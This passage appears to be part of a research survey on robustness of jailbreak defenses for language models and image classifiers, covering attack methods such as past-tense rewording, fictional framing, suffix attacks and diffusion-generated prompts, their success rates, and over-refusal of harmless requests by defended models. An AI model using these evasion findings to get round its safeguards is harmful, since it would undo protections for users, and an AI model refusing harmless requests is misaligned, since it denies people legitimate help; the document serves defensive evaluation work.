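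This is good evidence that the choice of training attacks affects robustness to new ones. It is less clear whether the number of kinds of attack matters, because each model trained on the output of a single automated attacker. The better model remained far from safe, with an average score of 0.272, down from 0.479. Against translation, its score on one of the two sets of requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this increase to slightly weaker safety training across languages.

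The same model refused none of 100 ordinary requests but answered only 44.4% of those in XSTest. It answered 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of harmless questions set in games or fiction. The trained attacker had relied heavily on fictional framing, and the defender had learned to refuse requests that used it. Markasserithodi and colleagues call this "the strength" of the defense because so many real jailbreaks use such framing, but they acknowledge that the model's refusals depend on framing rather than the user's intent.

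### Where the trade-off appears in language models

On this evidence, the trade-off seen in image classifiers appears in language models mainly as over-refusal. Training against one jailbreak sometimes made another more effective, as with GCG on Llama-3 and translation in *CHASE*, but these effects were small and inconsistent. The drop in answers to harmless requests was much larger. The refusals of requests for fiction also resemble the confusion in Theorem 1, since the model treats an innocent request as a disguised harmful one.

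Unlike the conflict in the theorem, over-refusal seems avoidable. A person can usually tell a question about killing a character in a video game from a request for help with murder, so the requests usually contain enough information for a model to distinguish them too. The low over-refusal in Dabas and colleagues' results suggests that some training methods make better use of this information than others.

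*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found almost no benefit from training on more kinds of attack. Its defense learns which of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to strengthen or weaken. The defense rejected 96.58% of attacks on average and refused 10.08% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones when it was trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts together. When it was trained on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected 96.44% of attacks and refused 10.32% of the harmless requests. Training on either kind of jailbreak alone gave rejection rates of 98.32% and 97.18%, with between 11% and 12% of the harmless requests refused.

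One explanation is that different jailbreaks mostly weaken the same internal refusal signal, which Yi and colleagues subtract in their version of latent adversarial training. Strengthening that signal would then help against all of them, so training on more kinds of attack would add little. But these rejection rates are so close to 100% that the test may be too easy to reveal a difference. The models in *MIXAT* and *CHASE* failed far more often against at least some attacks, and the choice of training attacks made a large difference for them.

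## Disputed question: when do stable features protect against a new attack?

If different jailbreaks all weaken one internal signal, a defender might gain more by stabilizing that signal than by collecting more attacks. Image researchers have pursued the same idea, that a network whose features barely change under known attacks may also have features that barely change under unknown ones. Dai and colleagues worked out when this inference is valid and based a training method on it.

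### A bound on the extra loss

In Dai and colleagues' terms, the source threat model S is the set of changes used in training, and the target threat model T is the set of changes the attacker uses. For any threat model N, let $L_N(f)$ be the average loss of a classifier f when the attacker picks the worst change in N for each image. The defender can estimate $L_S$ but needs $L_T$ to be small. If the adversary is unforeseen in their strict sense, T contains S, so $L_T$ is at least as large as $L_S$, and the question is how much larger it can be.

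To answer it, they split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a top classifier g that turns features into an output. The variation of h is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the same image, averaged over images:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

The bound follows in three steps.

1. For each image, the worst version in S and the worst version in T both lie in T(x). Their features are therefore at most V(h,T) apart on average.
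2. The top classifier stretches any distance between features by at most a factor σ.
3. The loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the output.

Together these give

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The right-hand side still depends on T, which the defender doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore need an expansion function, which is an increasing function s with s(0) = 0 such that V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor h the defender might learn. If one exists, the extra loss is at most ρσ·s(V(h,S)), and the defender can lower this limit by reducing variation on the known attacks alone.

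### A worked case, and one with no expansion function

Take an image of two pixels and a single feature, $h(x)=ax_1+bx_2$. The source attack can move the first pixel by up to 0.1 either way, and the target attack can move both pixels by up to 0.1. The variations are

$$V(h,S)=0.2\,|a|,\qquad V(h,T)=0.2\,(|a|+|b|).$$

Suppose training never makes |b| more than five times |a|. Then V(h,T) is at most 6 × V(h,S), so s(z) = 6z is an expansion function. With a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and σ = 2, the source variation is 0.1 and the extra loss is at most 1 × 2 × 6 × 0.1 = 1.2. A classifier with a loss of 0.3 under the source attack therefore has a loss of at most 1.5 under the target attack. If training halves a without changing the source loss, this limit falls to 0.9.

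Without the restriction on b, we can set a = 0 and b = 1. The source variation is then zero, while the target variation is 0.2. Since s(0) must be 0, no expansion function exists. The feature is perfectly stable under the known attack because it ignores the pixel that the attack changes, but this does not guarantee stability when the other pixel changes. Dai and colleagues give a more extreme example in which S contains only the unaltered image, so the source variation is zero for every network, however fragile.

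They prove that a linear expansion function exists between Lp balls when the feature extractor is linear and doesn't stretch some directions vastly more than others, a condition the limit on b above enforces. They have no such proof for neural networks, so they measured variation in 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that a straight line of modest slope lay above all the points. This is encouraging, but it covers only the networks they measured.

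The resulting predictions are loose. The table shows two networks trained on L∞ changes of 8/255 and attacked with changes twice as large. The second network had the stability training described below.

| Training | Source variation | Source loss | Predicted limit on target loss | Measured target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 4.90 | 0.93 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| With stability training | 0.98 | 1.26 | 3.64 | 1.76 |

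Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a limit of 12.85 rules out very little. For one network trained on L2 changes, the predicted limit of 1.16 was below the measured loss of 1.51, which is impossible for a true upper bound. One likely reason is that Dai and colleagues estimate variation by gradient search, which can miss the most distant pair of images. The theory is more useful for deciding what to train for than for predicting robustness.

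### Training for low variation

Variation regularization adds the source variation, multiplied by a strength λ, to the adversarial training loss. For each training image, it starts from two random points in the source ball, uses gradient steps to push their features as far apart as possible, and penalizes the network for the resulting distance. In the main experiments, the features are the network's final class scores.

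The table gives accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, the attacker may also use the source attack, so each target contains the source. The last column covers the source attack, larger L∞ and L2 changes, warping and recoloring.

| Source and λ | Clean | Source attack | L∞, 12/255 | Warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
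| L∞, 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 18.62 | 12.59 |
| L2, 0 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 6.44 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| L2, 1 | 85.21 | 67.38 | 13.43 | 34.40 | 11.77 |

L∞ training raises union accuracy from 2.48% to 12.59% but lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points. L2 training raises union accuracy by about as much and lowers clean accuracy by a third as much. Both networks improve most against warping, which no Lp ball describes well. The L∞ network's accuracy against larger L2 changes falls slightly, from 24.9% to 24.4%.

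Stability only partly substitutes for knowing the attacks. In a comparison by Dai and colleagues, the L∞ network with variation regularization reached 10.6% union accuracy and 72.9% clean accuracy. The same architecture trained on all the target attacks reached 27.2% and 77.8%.

The most impressive result comes from combining the method with PAT. With an LPIPS bound of 1, accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack rises from 9.8% to 30.8%, although union accuracy over L∞, L2, warping and recoloring rises only from 27.8% to 28.8%. With a bound of 0.5, union accuracy rises from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy falls only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Both resulting accuracies are slightly better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues' best network trained on all four attacks.

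That result counts against the idea that PAT protects only when its bound is large enough to include the attack. The small bound gave almost no protection by itself, but adding stability training extended protection to attacks well outside that bound. The gain depended heavily on λ, however, with union accuracy at 3.7% for λ = 0.05 and 24.9% for λ = 0.1. A defender who can't run the unknown attacks would have trouble choosing λ.

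Variation regularization can also stop a network from overfitting to the training attack. A network trained on a ten-step recoloring attack kept 86.6% accuracy against ten steps but only 39.1% against 100. Adding the regularizer during training raised accuracy against 100 steps to 72.9%.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and that they have no proof for neural networks. They add that the method works only if an expansion function exists, that it lowers clean accuracy, and that it can triple the computation needed for training. A version with a single gradient step needs less computation and works for L2 changes, but not for L∞ changes.

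### What the conditions require of a language model

Dai and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so applying their conditions to language models is an extrapolation. A tighter bound from their appendix suits the purpose better than the main one. It replaces variation with the distance from each target input to the nearest source input, measured in feature space:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x_1\in T(x)}\;\min_{x_2\in S(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big].$$

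For a representation-level defense, let h be the lower layers of the model, let S supply the hidden states the defender trained on, and let T contain every rewording or translation of a harmful request. The bound is small when each rewording produces a hidden state close to one from training and the layers above do not amplify the remaining difference. Suppose the upper layers can add at most 0.1 to the loss per unit of distance. If a rewording's hidden state is 2 units from the nearest training state, the extra loss is at most 0.2. If it is 50 units away, the limit is 5, and the model may well comply.

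LAT addresses the second condition by teaching the upper layers to refuse throughout a region around each trained state. Perturbing a given layer does not directly train the layers below it to map a Finnish translation into that region. That mapping has to come from pretraining, which may handle some rewordings well and others badly.

Some evidence suggests that disguises disrupt the first condition. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) rewrote harmful requests into harmless counterparts and applied the same jailbreak disguise to both. A linear classifier could separate the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests much better when the requests were plain than when they were disguised. The disguise had removed part of the distinction that a defense at those layers would rely on.

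A defender can also train a model's hidden states to be close together. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes Representation Bending, a descendant of circuit breakers that adds a loss term to make the hidden states of harmful texts similar to one another. This resembles variation regularization, except that variation regularization searches a defined set for the two versions of an input that are furthest apart. Similarity among a collection of harmful texts may not extend to a wording outside the collection.

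A stable feature may not be enough, because the model also has to act on it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) recounts a finding by Zhao and colleagues that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses. At the token that closes the user's turn, they group by whether the model will refuse. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. A defender who checked only the last token of the instruction would find a stable feature and could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

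### Requests in the past tense

Changing a request's tense is an easy way to test these conditions. "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?" differs little from "How to make a Molotov cocktail?", and a useful answer to either is much the same. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense, with up to 20 attempts per request. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

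| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

The R2D2 row matters most here because adversarial training on GCG suffixes did not protect the model against a change of tense. The exact figure depends on the judge. With a second judge, Llama-3-70B, the success rate of the past-tense attack on R2D2 was 56%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

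The attack worked less well on requests for harassment or disinformation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain more telltale words, which often trigger a refusal on their own. If so, the refusals depended partly on vocabulary, which is a stable feature only if the attacker doesn't change it.

They also note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages but fails to carry over to other tenses. The number of words a rewording changes is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behavior.

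Training on the missing examples fixed the problem but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 other requests. When the refusals made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. Refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%, and they reached 61% when refusals made up 30% of the mix. The model could learn to treat the two tenses alike, even on new requests, but its earlier training had not covered past-tense examples.

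### Closing the distribution gap

Hu and colleagues generalize this diagnosis. They cite the past-tense result, and a similar one for translation into rarely used languages, as signs of a distribution gap. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss around each prompt in a fixed dataset, but the prompts that could draw out a harmful answer are far more varied than that dataset. Searching harder around each training prompt doesn't reach the other harmful prompts.

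Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate the missing prompts. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can continue a prompt but can't easily work backward from an answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, including a missing prompt before a given answer. The method has four steps:

1. Fix the opening of a harmful answer and have the diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, fill in 1,000 prompts that might precede it.
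2. Give these prompts to the model that needs defending, score its answers for harm, and keep the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behavior, or 1,600 in all.
3. Run the continuous attack of Xhonneux and colleagues on the embeddings of each prompt.
4. Train the model to refuse under that attack, with a penalty if its answers to ordinary requests drift from the original model's.

Hu and colleagues limit the embedding perturbation only by the number of gradient steps, 20 or 40, so the defender doesn't have to choose a maximum size for it.

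A theorem supports the use of generated prompts. Let $R_{pop}$ be the average worst-case loss over the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful answers, and $R_{diff}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss never exceeds M in size, and the two distributions differ by at most ε on average (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), then

$$|R_{pop}-R_{diff}|\le 2M\varepsilon .$$

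With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. But Hu and colleagues don't measure ε, and keeping only the 16 best prompts changes the distribution to which the theorem applies. More fundamentally, the theorem concerns an average over prompts. An attacker looks for the one prompt that works, and a rare prompt hardly affects the average.

The results below are percentages for 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Best-of-N scrambles the letters and capitalization of a request up to 1,000 times. "Diffusion prompts" come from the same kind of generator that DAT uses. "Any attack" also includes repeated direct requests. The last column is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

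| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous attacks | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| *MIXAT* with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
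| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| *MIXAT* with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

The diffusion prompts are good evidence that the gap exists. Four defenses that cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3 to 3% to 9% failed on 77% to 94% of requests when attacked with these prompts. Even the MIXAT model, which was trained on rephrased requests, failed on most requests.

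The evidence that DAT closes the gap is weaker. Nearly all of its advantage is against the diffusion attack, and its training prompts came from the same diffusion method. This attack is close to foreseen for DAT by Dai and colleagues' definition, but new to the other defenses. DAT does about as well as *MIXAT* against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. Hu and colleagues didn't test past-tense requests or translations, so it is unknown whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

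Their other experiments do show that coverage matters. Raising the number of training prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 cut the success of diffusion prompts against Llama-3 from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts mattered at least as much. At equal helpfulness, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behavior resisted 78% of attacks, while one trained on the 16 least effective resisted 39%. A model trained on a single effective prompt per behavior resisted 46%. Chen and colleagues likewise made LAT more robust by training on samples that cover a wider range of harmful behavior.

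Training on generated prompts alone is not enough either. The model trained on them without the continuous attack resisted diffusion prompts best but failed against Best-of-N on 88% of requests. In terms of the two conditions, the generated prompts bring training states closer to the states that new wordings produce, and the continuous attack makes the upper layers less sensitive near those training states.

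After DAT, Llama-3 answered 46.4% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 66.0%. Continuous training alone caused about the same drop. On Qwen, the share fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, and accuracy on hard science questions fell from 61.9% to 58.4%. The circuit-breaker model's high XSTest score isn't comparable because its training data included XSTest. DAT also requires a diffusion model and a judge to generate and score 1,000 candidates for every harmful behavior.

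### Features that are too stable

A classifier that gives every image the same label has zero variation under every attack. It is also useless. Between this extreme and a good classifier lie networks that ignore differences they ought to notice, a fault called excessive invariance. If O(x) is the label a person would give, an adversarial example of this kind is an altered image x* with

$$O(x^*)\neq O(x)\quad\text{but}\quad f(x^*)=f(x).$$

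The usual adversarial example reverses this, since the label stays the same and the network's answer changes.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how severe the fault can be in ordinary networks. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backward, from its final activations to an image. It uses 1,000 of those activations as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one image with the ignored activations from another and ran the network backward. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 classes. A gradient-based version of the attack worked on a standard ResNet-152. The researchers blame the usual training loss, which trains a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but doesn't encourage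 it to use the rest.

Adversarial training can make this worse when its threat model allows changes that are too large. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered handwritten digits from MNIST until people read them as different digits. When the attack changed only a few pixels, an undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the successful examples. A network built to resist such changes agreed on 38%, though another robust network agreed on 58%. When the attack made small changes to many pixels, the undefended network did no better than the robust ones, and nearly all the networks disagreed with people on every example.

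*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest case. It reports an attack on an MNIST classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. People saw a new digit in 37% of the examples made by an automated attack and 88% of those made by hand. The classifier kept the old label, as the guarantee required, even when the digit had changed, so it agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones.

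A better distance would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance always placed an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class. We could then classify every image correctly by keeping one labeled example of each class and choosing the nearest. By the same argument, a feature space in which every harmful request lay closer to all other harmful requests than to any harmless one would give us a perfect detector of harm. An imperfect distance can still help, as LPIPS does for images.

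Over-refusal is analogous to excessive invariance, and a model that refuses everything corresponds to the constant classifier. "How do I kill a Python process?" has the same structure and verb as a request for help with murder, but the right response is different. A model that refuses both is insensitive to a change that matters. In the past-tense experiment, increasing the share of refusals in training led to more refusals of harmless requests.

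Nobody may notice when a classifier misreads an altered digit, but a person whose harmless request is refused notices at once and can rephrase. Defenses can also damage a language model in ways that a test for refusal wording would miss. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that representation-level defenses applied to early layers cut attack success to 0% while the model produced garbled text. It therefore measures gibberish on safe prompts separately.

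Over-refusal may also be easier to repair than it looks. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* recounts Zhao and colleagues' result, which also shows that a model can refuse a request that its hidden states mark as harmless. The model then still contains the information that separates harmful from harmless requests, but doesn't use it when refusing. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same in their reversible image classifier, where activations that weren't used in the decision still contained evidence about the class. They proposed training the network so that those activations no longer help predict the label, which pushes the evidence into the part that makes the decision.

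## Disputed question: do held-out attacks measure robustness to unforeseen ones?

Nearly all the evidence about robustness to new attacks comes from experiments that leave some known attacks out of training and then test on them. Researchers disagree about how much such tests can show, partly because they use the word "unseen" for quite different experiments.

| Test | What the attacker does | What a pass supports |
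|---|---|---|
| New sample of a known attack | Uses fresh examples from a source that also supplied training examples | The defense did not just memorize its training examples |
| Fixed attack of an unseen kind | Uses a published method that the defender left out of training, without changing it for this defense | The defense withstands that method as it stands, and perhaps close relatives |
| Adaptive attack | Studies the defense and designs an attack for it | An attacker with this much skill and computing time failed |

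### New samples of familiar data

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much testing a classifier on datasets it was trained on can overstate its performance on new ones. Fomin trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. On new prompts from some of the same datasets, the AUC (the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one) was 0.997. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. Accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

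Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can often label a prompt correctly by recognizing its dataset. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same hidden states 89% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, because removing the ones found barely changed the AUC. *False Sense of Security* (2025) had raised a similar objection to earlier work, which reported near-perfect detection after testing on the datasets used in training.

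Fomin also warns that testing on a held-out dataset measures how well a classifier handles a change in the data, not how well it resists someone trying to get past it.

### A network that passed a held-out test by accident

A fixed attack of an unseen kind is a harder test, but a model can pass it because the attack is broken. Tramèr and Boneh found a clear case of this on MNIST. The table shows percent accuracy under L2 changes of up to 2. The Boundary Attack uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients. The last column shows accuracy under the most damaging of three attacks for each image.

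| Training | PGD | Boundary Attack | Worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| L2 only | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| L∞, L1 and L2 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

The L∞ network had never trained on L2 attacks, so PGD with an L2 bound was a held-out attack for it. The L∞ network scored higher on that test than the network trained on L2 changes, but almost all of its apparent robustness was illusory.

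Tramèr and Boneh traced the illusion to the network's first layer, which had learned filters of the form ReLU(α(x − 0.3)). Such a filter outputs zero until a pixel value x exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and an L∞ attack limited to 0.3 can't push them past the threshold, but an L2 attack can because it may change a few pixels by more than 0.3. With α = 1, raising a pixel from 0 to 0.5 changes the filter's output from 0 to 0.2. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so PGD can't use it to find which pixels to raise. This is gradient masking, which ordinary adversarial training produced without anyone designing it.

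The network trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds, which helps explain why its union accuracy was only 52.4%. That figure includes gradient-free attacks. Its accuracy against each gradient-based attack alone was between 70.0% and 75.7%.

The same comparison can also provide evidence that a network does not mask gradients. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on L∞ and L1 changes had 83.4% accuracy under a gradient-free L1 attack and 63.1% under a gradient-based one. This is the expected order without masking, because an attacker can then use the gradients to find stronger attacks.

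### Defenses that failed when other people tested them

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was among nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defenses' creators had all claimed robustness to an attacker who knows the network, but seven of the defenses depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradients with approximations, averaged over the randomness, or rewrote the problem so that gradients stayed usable. Six of the seven defenses then kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the other kept 55%. (Some of these figures are for defenses tested without the adversarial training their creators had combined them with.) Mądry-style adversarial training was one of the two defenses without the problem,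 and its 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was consistent with the original claims.

Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a defense is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on its size sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses.
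- A larger bound doesn't make the attack more successful.

These became routine checks for image defenses. In the guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected the field's accepted practices and remarked that most papers proposing a defense are soon refuted. Almost no defense papers tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

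*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The defenses' creators had already tested almost all of them against attacks they called adaptive, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out how to change it for the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known techniques.

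Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they selected, but they picked papers that illustrated different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how often defenses fail. They did report every defense they selected. They also found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive evaluation. AutoAttack, the automated test researchers now run as a standard first check, can therefore miss weaknesses. For example, its results greatly overstated the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

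Fomin notes that stronger adaptive attacks also broke most of the language model defenses that researchers re-examined in 2025.

### AttentionSwitch and the near-tie

*AttentionSwitch* appears to be an exception to the pattern in image classifiers, since its training attacks made almost no difference to its average score. The defense leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It multiplies the output of each selected attention head by a number between one fifth and five, computed from the head's internal state. Training selects which 20% of the heads to rescale and learns the multipliers at the same time. The rescaling happens only while the model processes the prompt.

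The test covered five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, DeepSeek, OpenChat-3.5, Vicuna and Gemma-3. Each model was tested on 235 prompts of each of nine kinds: plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, PAIR and six gradient-based token-search methods, including GCG. Training used 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones. The average rejection rate was 96.44% when the harmful training prompts were all plain requests and 96.58% when they came from three families.

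An ordinary image classifier has almost no robustness to build on, but these chat models already rejected 71.2% of the attacks without a defense, averaged over the five. They also refused 8.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with about 10% when defended. The training targets were refusals in the models' own style, so the defense only had to make an existing response more reliable, and fifteen plain requests might be enough for that.

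Several of the attacks were also too weak to test robustness. Undefended Llama-3.1 rejected 94.5% of plain harmful requests and 97.4% of the prompts from one gradient-based method, which means the attack made the model slightly more likely to refuse.

The averages are nearly tied, but the worst results differ widely. The lowest rejection rate for any model and attack was 84.7% after training on plain requests and 72.8% after training on three families. The 72.8% was for DeepSeek on human-written jailbreaks, a family it had trained on. When trained on plain requests instead, DeepSeek rejected 93.2% of them. With only five training examples per family, this could easily be due to an unlucky choice of examples.

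The fixed prompts don't show what happens when the attacker can respond to the defense, which is a more important question. A second experiment reran PAIR and GCG against the defended models. The table gives rejection rates (%) for PAIR, using the version trained on plain requests.

| Model | No defense | Defended, fixed prompts | Defended, PAIR rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 98.3 | 78.3 |
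| DeepSeek-7B | 37.9 | 84.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 30.2 | 89.4 | 75.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 47.2 | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.9 | 97.4 | 89.4 |

PAIR's average success rate across the models tripled, from 6.2% to 18.5%. On Llama-3.1, the defense's apparent benefit shrank from 27 points to 7, which is not much larger than the sampling error. GCG's success rate rose less, and the average rejection rate over both rerun attacks was 85.23%. The defense still helped a great deal on the other four models.

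Even 85% is probably too high, because PAIR and GCG are general-purpose attacks, and rerunning them does not exploit how this defense works. Tramèr and colleagues found that adaptive tests of roughly this kind had missed serious weaknesses in image defenses.

### Leaving out a whole family

Other researchers in 2026 held out entire families of attack, with very different results. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports the most favorable result, for AdvGuard, a detector for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Its developers trained it four times, leaving out one of four attack families each time. It caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing families, with no false alarms.

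That is close to perfect, but all four families pursue the same goal. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. Given Fomin's findings, AdvGuard may have partly learned to recognize that pool. Testing it on harmless prompts from another source would help show whether it did.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues ran a more demanding test on MTK, a jailbreak detector, in *Beyond AUROC* (2026). MTK compares a prompt's hidden states at each layer with those of known harmless and harmful prompts (*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, 2026). Its reference set contains no real jailbreaks, so every jailbreak family is held out.

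Tehabsim and colleagues tested the detector on twelve families of published jailbreaks, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users. On Llama-3, it caught 74.2% of attacks on average, but only 0.2% of one family, SAA, which adds a template and a suffix to the request. The suffix hid the request from the detector. Removing it from a larger set of SAA prompts raised detection from 0.7% to 96.9%. Yet a simple filter that flags improbable text caught all the SAA prompts on the same model.

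They then fixed the gap by replacing 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA. The table shows detection rates in percent, averaged over three reference sets.

| Model | SAA before | SAA after | Other eleven before | Other eleven after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 72.7 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 100.0 | 56.3 | 49.2 |
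| Mistral | 43.8 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 9.5 |

The repair worked on three models but somewhat worsened results on the other attack families, much as training an image classifier on an extra norm can reduce some of its robustness. On Mistral, it made all the results worse. In a control experiment on Llama-3, replacing the same reference prompts with ordinary harmful ones left SAA detection at 0.2%.

The results also depended on which harmless prompts were used to set the detection threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set it on a curated collection of instructions, MTK appeared to catch 93.3% of attacks on Llama-3, but it flagged 11.6% of real users' harmless prompts instead of the intended 5%. On the other models, this false-alarm rate reached 27.2%. With a stricter target false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the detectors based on a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.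 All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the detector could do at least as well.

### A protocol for a fair test

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare two defenses, A and B, on the same 200 harmful requests. These experiments suggest the following procedure.

1. Group the attacks by how they work and hold out whole groups. The six gradient-based methods in *AttentionSwitch* would count as one group. Use only the remaining groups for training and for choosing settings.
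2. Run every attack on the undefended model first, and drop any that rarely succeeds.
3. Run each held-out attack at several strengths, for the reason that UAR uses several distortion sizes. For a jailbreak, strength could mean the number of attempts per request.
4. Give the finished defense, with its code and weights, to people who did not build it. Let them design an attack, and report how much time and computation they used.
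5. Measure refusals of harmless requests, including ordinary ones from real users, and compare the defenses at similar refusal rates.
6. Use one judge throughout and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.
7. Report the average over groups, the worst group, and the share of requests that the model refuses under every attack.

The judge needs checking because harm is hard to define. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that one evaluator may count an answer as a successful jailbreak while another does not, so a change of evaluator can look like progress. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that a standard classifier had marked as harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on.

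The invented results below show the percentage of harmful requests each model refuses, with 10 or 100 attempts per request. Both defenses refuse about 10% of harmless requests.

| Test | A, 10 attempts | A, 100 attempts | B, 10 attempts | B, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 100 | 99 | 94 | 88 |
| Optimized suffixes | 99 | 98 | 93 | 86 |
| Translation | 99 | 97 | 91 | 84 |
| Encoded requests | 78 | 58 | 90 | 82 |
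| Average of the four | 94 | 88 | 92 | 85 |
| Refused under all four | 77 | 55 | 84 | 74 |
| Adaptive attack | 62 | 41 | 81 | 66 |

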